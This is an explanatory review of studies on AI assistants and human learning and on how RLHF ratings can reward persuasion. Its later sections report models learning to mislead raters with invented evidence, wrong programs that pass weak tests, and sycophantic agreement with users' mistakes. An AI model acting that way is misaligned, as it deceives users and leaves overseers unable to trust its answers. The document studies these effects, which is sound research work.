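| Help during the 14 choices | Accepted wrong recommendations | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
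| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |

People who read contrasts with the predicted choice scored 8 points higher on the unaided test than people who read one-sided explanations, a small to medium effect (0.35 standard deviations) equal to less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate during the 14 choices, at 56 and 58 percent. People who read contrasts with the predicted choice also scored 6 points higher than people who read contrasts with a random one, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is less certain that predicting the mistake matters.

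The comparison with people who had no AI needs more caution. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20 percent or kept picking the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI help. This may have made those groups look better, although adjusting for starting scores should remove some of the bias. The exclusions do not affect the comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations, because the same rule applied to both groups.

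The contrasts improved people's skill but did not make them better at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help found the right exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without it. The design made these mistakes hard to catch, because the AI contrasted its wrong recommendation with an even worse alternative. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that criticising a participant's own choice made the AI more persuasive. An explanation that correctly anticipates what someone is thinking may convince them for that reason, even when its conclusion is wrong.

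### Fitting the lesson to the learner

An assistant could apply the same idea to the coat by pointing out that adding 30 percent to 84 gives 109.20, which would be right only if the shop had calculated the discount from the sale price. The contrast helps if the student was about to make that mistake, but not if her difficulty is that she can't solve 0.70 × p = 84.

The assistant can avoid some of this guesswork by first asking how she would begin. If she has no idea, she probably needs a full solution. If she answers 109.20, she needs the contrast, and if she has written the equation, she needs only the next step. She has to send one extra message, which is reasonable for someone who wants to learn.

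Macina and colleagues train their tutoring models never to give a student the solution, either by stating it or by leaving only a trivial step. This is a sensible precaution against doing the student's homework, but a strict version would rule out the full solution that a novice may need. The assistant could instead solve the rent problem in full and leave the coat problem to her, so that she gets a worked example but still has a problem to solve herself.

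Whichever lesson she gets, what she does next affects how much she learns from it. The assistant could ask her to explain why the equation starts with the old price, or give her another problem to solve without help. If she solves it, she has probably learned the method. If she asks for that answer too, the assistant should find out which step she can't do, because she is unlikely to need a longer version of the same explanation.

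## What can people do when the AI help is taken away?

When a student solves a problem with an assistant's help, her score reflects the assistant's ability as well as her own. Several recent trials separated the two by ending with an unaided test. In most of them, people who had used AI did worse on that test than people who had worked alone.

### Answers and hints in mathematics practice

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics problems and later worked without AI. During practice, some students had no AI, some had GPT-4 in an interface like ChatGPT's ("GPT Base"), and some had GPT-4 with prompts designed to protect learning ("GPT Tutor").

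GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 percent, but its users scored 17 percent lower on the exam than students who never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who never had AI.

Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, describes GPT Tutor's prompt as structured, with step-by-step hints. The prompt also contained the solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and could get it wrong. The two versions therefore differed in the information they were given as well as in how they taught, and the trial can't show how much each difference mattered. Bastani and colleagues mainly blame students' use of GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. According to Bailey, students asked for answers, copied them and moved on.

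GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, and GPT Base also raised them substantially, though far less. In the exam, GPT Tutor's users had no clear advantage over students who had practised alone, so a developer who looked only at practice grades would overestimate how much it taught. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the trial does not show that they taught more than ordinary practice does.

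### A supervised tutor in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial with much closer supervision. The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools who were using Eedi's mathematics platform. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform either gave a written hint about that mistake or opened a text chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. Students were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help.

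LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would lead the student to find the mistake. Its prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. A human tutor read every message before the student saw it and could approve, edit or replace it.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
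|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column comes closest to an unaided test, because students answered a new problem before getting any help with it. Much of tutoring's advantage over written hints did not carry over to these new problems. LearnLM's lead fell from 28 percentage points on the second try at the same question to 10 points on the next topic, and human tutors' lead fell from 26 points to less than 5.

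Students who had chatted with LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic than students who had chatted with a person. The plausible range is from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher, and the team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. This is promising for a trial the team calls exploratory. But *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports a study that reached the opposite conclusion about AI tutors and human teachers.

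The supervising tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. When tutors edited a message, the most common reason was pacing (44.3 percent of edits). One tutor described LearnLM asking a student to think further about an answer that was already correct, when the student wanted to move on. No students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how many would have lost patience with its questions.

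### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

Most students who use an AI assistant have nobody checking its messages. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied a study assistant that the University of Maryland made available in ordinary courses. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o and could draw on course materials that the instructor had selected.

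Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle to about the 18th percentile. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were first in their family to attend university.

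Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the trial does not support its main claims. Only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Bartanen would expect almost no effect on average grades when so few students used the assistant.

A simple calculation supports him. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which is only marginally significant. If the whole loss came from the 15 percent of students who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent,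 even though many of these students had opened the assistant only once.

Access might also have affected students who never opened the assistant. Some may have taken its arrival as permission to use ChatGPT, and some instructors may have changed how they taught. Or the groups may have differed by chance. Although the trial had more than 2,000 students, it randomly assigned only 30 instructors, and a few strict graders among them could shift the averages. Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unaided test, because they depend partly on work that students do with whatever help they can find.

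Bartanen's other objection is that the assistant hardly tutored anyone. By default it gave direct answers, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The later version of the paper reports that 73.8 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Bartanen quotes the researchers as saying that their findings do not establish the effects of "more scaffolded AI tutoring".

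Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a more hopeful study in the same month. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the study, in which 6,000 middle school students in Arizona got access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor gave step-by-step help by text, voice or drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on an end-of-year standardized test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

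The Arizona study is better evidence about use than about learning, because it did not assign students at random and the regular users may have been more motivated. Half the students solved two or more problems a week, perhaps because their teachers set the work. By contrast, *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials in which nearly half of the elementary school students assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never opened it, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

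### Learning a new tool at work

Adults learning on the job often have to finish a task at the same time, which gives them a reason to let the assistant do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes, and half the programmers could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

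According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. That difference of 17 percentage points is a relative fall of about 25 percent, which is larger than the 17 percent fall in the Turkish exam. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

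The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill people need most when they check an assistant's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
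|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the average for the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. People in the first and fourth rows pasted in code from the assistant, but only those in the first row then asked how it worked.

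The groups are tiny, however, and the researchers defined them after watching what people did. More curious or able programmers may have asked more questions, and they might have scored well anyway. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have been struggling from the start.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one crowdworking platform, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Researchers who can only ask participants not to use AI can't be sure that their comparison group worked without it.

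### Giving up sooner

A person who has used AI may do badly without it because she hasn't learned the method or because she gives up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recorded both how many problems people solved and how often they skipped one. In three online experiments, some participants worked with GPT-5 for part of a session of about 15 minutes, then lost access without warning and had three more problems to do alone. The other participants had no AI at any point.

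| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed about 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers instead based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the practice. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

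The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. The clearest evidence that they give up comes from the reading experiment, which had 168 participants. Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers and got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. A student who needs to pass an exam might behave differently.

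In the repeat, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those people solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for the group without AI. People who had access to the assistant but didn't use it solved 89 percent. All these groups had scored about equally well on a test before practice, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

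Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people find their own work slow by comparison. The results would look similar if people who copied answers had missed the practice. A test the next day could help separate these explanations, because impatience should fade overnight while the effects of missed practice would remain. But the researchers tested people only immediately after removing the assistant.

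The assistant had the solution to each problem in its prompt, so its mistakes can't explain the results. A more accurate model would not have given users more practice.

### Judging news without the chatbot

The conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo talked people out of conspiracy theories did not show whether those people had become better at judging claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) built a similar system to test this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Their chatbot, based on GPT-4o with web search, used persuasive arguments to guide people towards the correct verdict on pairs of news headlines and images.

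The analysis covers 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with the chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without it. Their accuracy was, on average, about 21 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it.

Accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but people took both tests after talking to the chatbot.

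The judgments at the start of each session better reflect lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot since the previous session. Accuracy on these judgments fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. People may have been tired or still relying on the chatbot when they judged new items right after a long discussion, then recovered before the next session.

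The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI. The fakes in the last session may have been harder to spot, or people may have grown bored with the task, so the result does not show that the chatbot made anyone worse at judging news. But three sessions of accurate arguments produced no measurable improvement, which is evidence against the idea that talking people out of false beliefs also teaches them to recognise false claims.

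Rani and colleagues also used a language model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave away the answer immediately were worse (−0.31). During the conversations, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, but not significantly. This resembles the trade-off between quick answers and practice in the assistance dilemma. But the researchers tested many strategies, so some correlations will have arisen by chance, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

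### How few studies measure learning

Trials like these are rare. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and recorded the strongest evidence about learners in each.

| Evidence about learners | Studies that reach this level |
|---|---|
| Quality of the tutor's teaching, as judged by people or models | 76 |
| Effects on later behaviour or on the task | 27 |
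| Measured learning by real people | 10 |
| Transfer to new material, or learning that lasted | 1 |

The counts are cumulative, so the 10 studies that measured learning are among the 76 in the first row. Many of the 88 papers had a purpose other than showing that people learned, such as proposing a way to estimate what a student knows or building a simulated student. But even among the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured human learning.

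Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, but that their effect depends on how they structure the help, whether students engage with it, and when and how researchers measure the result. They cite one system that engaged students more than reading did but did not produce significantly more learning in the short term, which researchers could not have found by rating the tutor's questions.

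According to the review, better evidence from everyday use is slow to arrive because access alone does not produce tutoring, and the companies that run assistants mostly see what people do with them, not what people can do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes more generally that usage data covers huge numbers of people but does not record whether their skills are growing. Controlled studies can measure how skills form, but they are small.

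### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in much more than whether people had AI.

| Trial | What the assistant did | Comparison | Final test | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish schools, GPT Base | Answered on request | Practice without AI | Exam | Worse |
| Turkish schools, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Practice without AI | Exam | About the same |
| British schools | Asked questions, with a tutor checking | Human tutor | First question on the next topic | Probably better |
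| Maryland courses | Mostly answered directly | Courses without the assistant | Course grades | Worse, for unclear reasons |
| Programmers | Wrote or explained code | Same tasks without AI | Quiz soon afterwards | Worse |
| Fractions and reading | Answered on request | Same problems without AI | Three more problems | Worse |
| News | Argued for the correct verdict | The same people four weeks earlier | New headlines | Worse, for unclear reasons |

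The most plausible explanation for the pattern is that people did better without the assistant when it had left more of the thinking to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* interprets the trials this way too. The strongest evidence is the Turkish trial, because it compared two versions of the same model. Programmers who asked for explanations and people who asked for hints with fractions also did better than those who wanted only answers, but in both cases the participants chose how to use the assistant.

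Another experiment fits the same account. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school students to practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor called Numi. FutureEd reports that the researchers think Numi helped because it took students through their mistakes step by step. After a wrong answer, students without Numi saw a worked example, which they could easily skim.

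The comparison group also matters. Students in the British trial who didn't get LearnLM got a human tutor or a hint, and nobody had to practise without help. In the Turkish trial, the comparison group practised without AI, and even the students who used the version with hints only matched that group. The two results are compatible, because good AI tutoring could be as useful as a short chat with a human tutor and still add little to what students learn from practising alone.

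The prompts for GPT Tutor and LearnLM also described the mistakes a student was likely to make, and LearnLM's included the student's actual wrong answer. A general assistant usually has only the homework question, unless it asks for the student's own attempt.

The adults had particularly strong reasons to hand the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as quickly as they could. Anthropic notes that the programmers knew a quiz would follow, but their pay did not depend on their scores. The people solving fractions earned nothing extra for correct answers. These conditions resemble a busy workplace more than a course someone has chosen to take, so the results show what tends to happen when people can get the answer and have little reason to learn.

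Testing people soon after they use AI could lower or raise their scores. Most of the adults took their test within minutes, when they could still be tired or irritated at losing the assistant. A student who copied an answer may also remember it for a few minutes and score higher than she would a week later.

None of these trials measured an acceptance gap. The assistants for fractions had the correct solutions, and before their trial Rani and colleagues removed the news items their chatbot had misjudged. The programmers' trouble with debugging questions suggests that they would also have missed mistakes in an assistant's code, but nobody planted any to test this. A fuller trial would randomly assign people to receive answers, hints, complete explanations or no AI, test them on new problems a week later, and also measure the acceptance gap.

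## Why can ordinary ratings reward persuasion?

Finding out what people can do a week after a lesson takes at least a week, whereas a rater can compare two answers in minutes. RLHF therefore usually starts from comparisons, and the developer has to turn them into a score that training can raise. A widely used method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give it in roughly this form:

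P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the user's question, y and y′ are two answers to it, and P is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The reward r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives y. The function σ converts t, the difference between the two scores, into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 for y gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

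The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the example of the coat that costs 84 euros after a 30 percent reduction, one answer gives the original price as 120 euros, in two plain lines of algebra. The other gives 109.20 euros, which is wrong, in a polished paragraph. If 30 percent of raters calculate the price and choose 120, and the rest choose the better-written answer, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The data contain only the raters' choices and don't show who did the calculation.

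### When a rater can check only some answers

A simplified rater makes it easier to see when ratings favour persuasion. She approves or rejects one answer at a time, and three numbers determine how often she approves:

- q, the assistant's accuracy, is the share of its answers that are right.
- v is the share of answers that she can verify. She approves these only if they are right.
- c is the probability that she approves an answer she can't verify. It measures how convincing the text is.

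Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally easy to verify, and equally convincing when she can't verify them. She then approves a share qv of all answers because she has checked them and found them right, and a share (1 − v)c because they sound right:

Expected approval = qv + (1 − v)c

If a rater can verify a share v of answers, one more percentage point of accuracy adds v points of approval, and one more point of convincingness adds 1 − v. If she can verify 30 percent of answers, accuracy adds 0.3 points and convincingness adds 0.7.

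| v = 30% | Accuracy | Convincingness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points more accurate | 60% | 50% | 53% |
| 10 points more convincing | 50% | 60% | 57% |

The result of training also depends on how easily the assistant can become more accurate or more convincing. If it could gain 10 points of accuracy as easily as 3 points of convincingness, accuracy would still bring more approval (3 points compared with 2.1). But on questions near the limit of what the assistant can do, better wording is probably easier to learn than better answers.

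The simplified rater accepts a share v + (1 − v)c of right answers and (1 − v)c of wrong ones, so her acceptance gap is v. More convincing text raises both shares equally, so the gap stays the same. An explanation that makes answers easier to check raises v and widens the gap, but each extra point of v changes approval by q − c. If the assistant is right 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9) and its text convinces 70 percent of the time (c = 0.7), raising v from 30 to 50 percent lifts approval from 76 to 80 percent. If it is right half the time and convinces 80 percent of the time, the same change lowers approval from 71 to 65 percent. Checkable explanations therefore lower ratings when the assistant convinces more often than it is right, which is when users most need to check.

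Real raters differ from this one. A right answer may be easier to defend than a wrong one, so accuracy may earn some approval even from people who can't check. The formula also leaves out learning. Even if the rater could verify every answer, so that approval equaled accuracy, an assistant would gain no approval by explaining a method that the reader could use again.

### An experiment with the story missing

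In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's judgment. In their question-answering task, Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. One of the reward models was trained on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two models and pick the better one. The study had 35 people judge the model's answers from before and after training. They could read the text, had three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment.

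Training the language model with this general reward model raised the share of its wrong answers that people approved from 46.7 percent to 70.2 percent, but did not raise its accuracy. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with a reward model built for the task, and in a programming task where the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were mistaken |
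|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Two simple programming tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The model invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that the human judges wrote.

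Researchers often cited the experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story the question was about. The model in training received only the start of the story, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases was not enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

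They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent in the original experiment.

The simplified rater accounts for both results. A reward model without the story can't verify anything, so v is close to zero and nearly all the reward comes from convincingness. The model in training hadn't seen most of the story either, so it could hardly have become more accurate. Approval should therefore rise while accuracy stays flat, as in the original experiment. With the full story, v is above zero and the model can find the right answer, so accuracy should rise too. The formula explains only the direction of these changes and can't predict a figure like 72 percent.

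The improvement could also have come from replacing the model, so Chandna and colleagues ran the new set-up again with the story missing or cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. In this run they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, and they concluded that the model had stopped exploiting the reward. But a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after the repair, about 28 percent of the total, had become more convincing. They also repaired only one of the three set-ups.

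Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything either. This is reasonable for raters, since the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and the judges had three minutes. But a judge can look up a quotation in the text, which a reward model can't do if it isn't given the text. An appendix to the 2024 paper lists the training inputs, and the story is not among them, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

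When half the answers are right, the simplified rater misjudges (1 − v)/2 of them however convincing the text is, because convincing text leads her to approve right answers as well as wrong ones. By this formula, the rise in people's mistaken judgments from 40.8 to 48.2 percent corresponds to a fall in v from about 18 to 4 percent. That would mean the arguments became harder to check as well as more convincing, which fits the descriptions of the texts. With the other reward model, people were mistaken 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. If about half the answers were right, the arguments for wrong answers must have been more convincing than those for right ones.

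In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. But the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. Rewarding accuracy alone removes the incentive to persuade, but it doesn't reward good explanations either.

### Agreeing with the user

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a user's false belief. If the shopper writes "I think the coat used to cost 109.20 euros", a sycophantic assistant confirms it.

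Shapira and colleagues worked out when RLHF makes a model agree with users more often. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. In the idealised case, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than responses that correct the user.

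Suppose an assistant initially agrees with a mistaken user 20 percent of the time, and agreeing responses always score 1 point higher than corrections. Training raises the share of agreement to 40 percent with β = 1 and to 65 percent with β = 2. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, the share falls to 8 percent with β = 1. In this account, training strengthens a tendency the model already has, so an assistant that never agreed with the mistake would not start agreeing.

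Training can make agreement more common even when raters reliably reject the worst agreeing answers. Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the shopper. Nine of them each beat the correction with 60 percent of raters, and the tenth contains such an obvious blunder that only 1 percent prefer it to the correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answers then score slightly lower on average than the correction, so very weak training makes agreement a little rarer. But with β = 1, agreement rises from 20 to 25 percent, because training almost eliminates the answer with the blunder and makes the other nine more common.

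Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They also had a model generate several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

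So true answers earned a higher reward on most questions, even though users were pushing for false ones. That is better than the simplified rater with v = 30 percent might suggest, perhaps because a reward model has learned many of the facts itself. But training still does harm on some questions, which the average doesn't show, and an RLHF-trained model the researchers tested was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

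Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because someone who believes 109.20 is right will mark down the correction. If they are right, this would affect Chatbot Arena and any product that trains on its users' reactions. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from paid raters. They accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgments.

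### Training for persuasion itself

If a reward measured only whether people changed their minds, v would be zero by design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a reward in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which was nearly always told to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the assistant generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

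This made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. The opinion change produced by Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that large developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less and so gave the reward model less to choose from.

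The replies became persuasive mainly by including more information. The reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation in the open-weight models. Models were more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals, and 27 percent more persuasive than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to focus on facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

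Facts and figures helped readers in the earlier examples because anyone could check the multiplication in text B. But few people will check more than one or two facts in a long list. If each of 25 claims independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one is false, yet a rater who checks one claim at random will find an error only 10 percent of the time. She may well prefer a reply with 25 claims to one with five, because it looks better supported.

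This experiment shows what a fairly simple procedure finds when persuasion is the only goal. The procedure needed no information about whether claims were true, and nobody set it up to find false ones. The experiment does not show what ordinary ratings reward, because ordinary raters do not report how far an answer has changed their political views.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Raters could still help if they gave good marks to informative explanations and poor marks to empty ones. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz's *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the classic study of empty reasons, introduced the term "placebic" for such information. An experimenter asked 120 people at a university photocopier for permission to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies" and others heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if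 the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The photocopier experiment is weak evidence about raters. The empty reason worked only for small favours, although popular accounts often conclude that any reason will do. Each figure also comes from only 15 to 25 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the extra effect of the empty reason on small favours was 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be due to chance. In a partial replication, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), people were less willing to help someone who said "I don't want to wait" than someone who said "I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason.

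A newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), addresses the question more directly. In it, 189 Americans chose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third also read a placebic explanation, which gives no real reason, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. Another third read an informative explanation, such as that this person will live long and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases alone.

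On this unaided test, people who had read informative explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for people who had read empty (placebic) ones and 2.87 for people who had read none. The informative group clearly did better than the placebic group, but its advantage over the group with no explanations was significant only for the bonus money people earned, not for the error in years (p = 0.07). People's satisfaction with the assistant was statistically equivalent whether its explanations were informative or placebic. A developer who trained on that rating would have almost no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

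More specific questions might do better. Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, but Shymanski and colleagues could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence in these ratings. People who made smaller errors on the test gave higher ratings on this question, but they answered it after taking the test, an experience raters usually don't have.

Developers increasingly use language models to judge text, so it also matters whether these models detect useless explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both to write explanations and to read them. The models explained a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then made 2,730 judgments about those forecasts. In an earlier study, the two models' explanations had scored 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility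 and coherence.

These well-rated explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five tasks. In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 45.0 percent of the time with no explanation, 47.9 percent with the correct explanation and 45.8 percent with an explanation of a different week's forecast. Their confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the correct explanation and to 3.90 with the mismatched one, though the second increase just missed significance.

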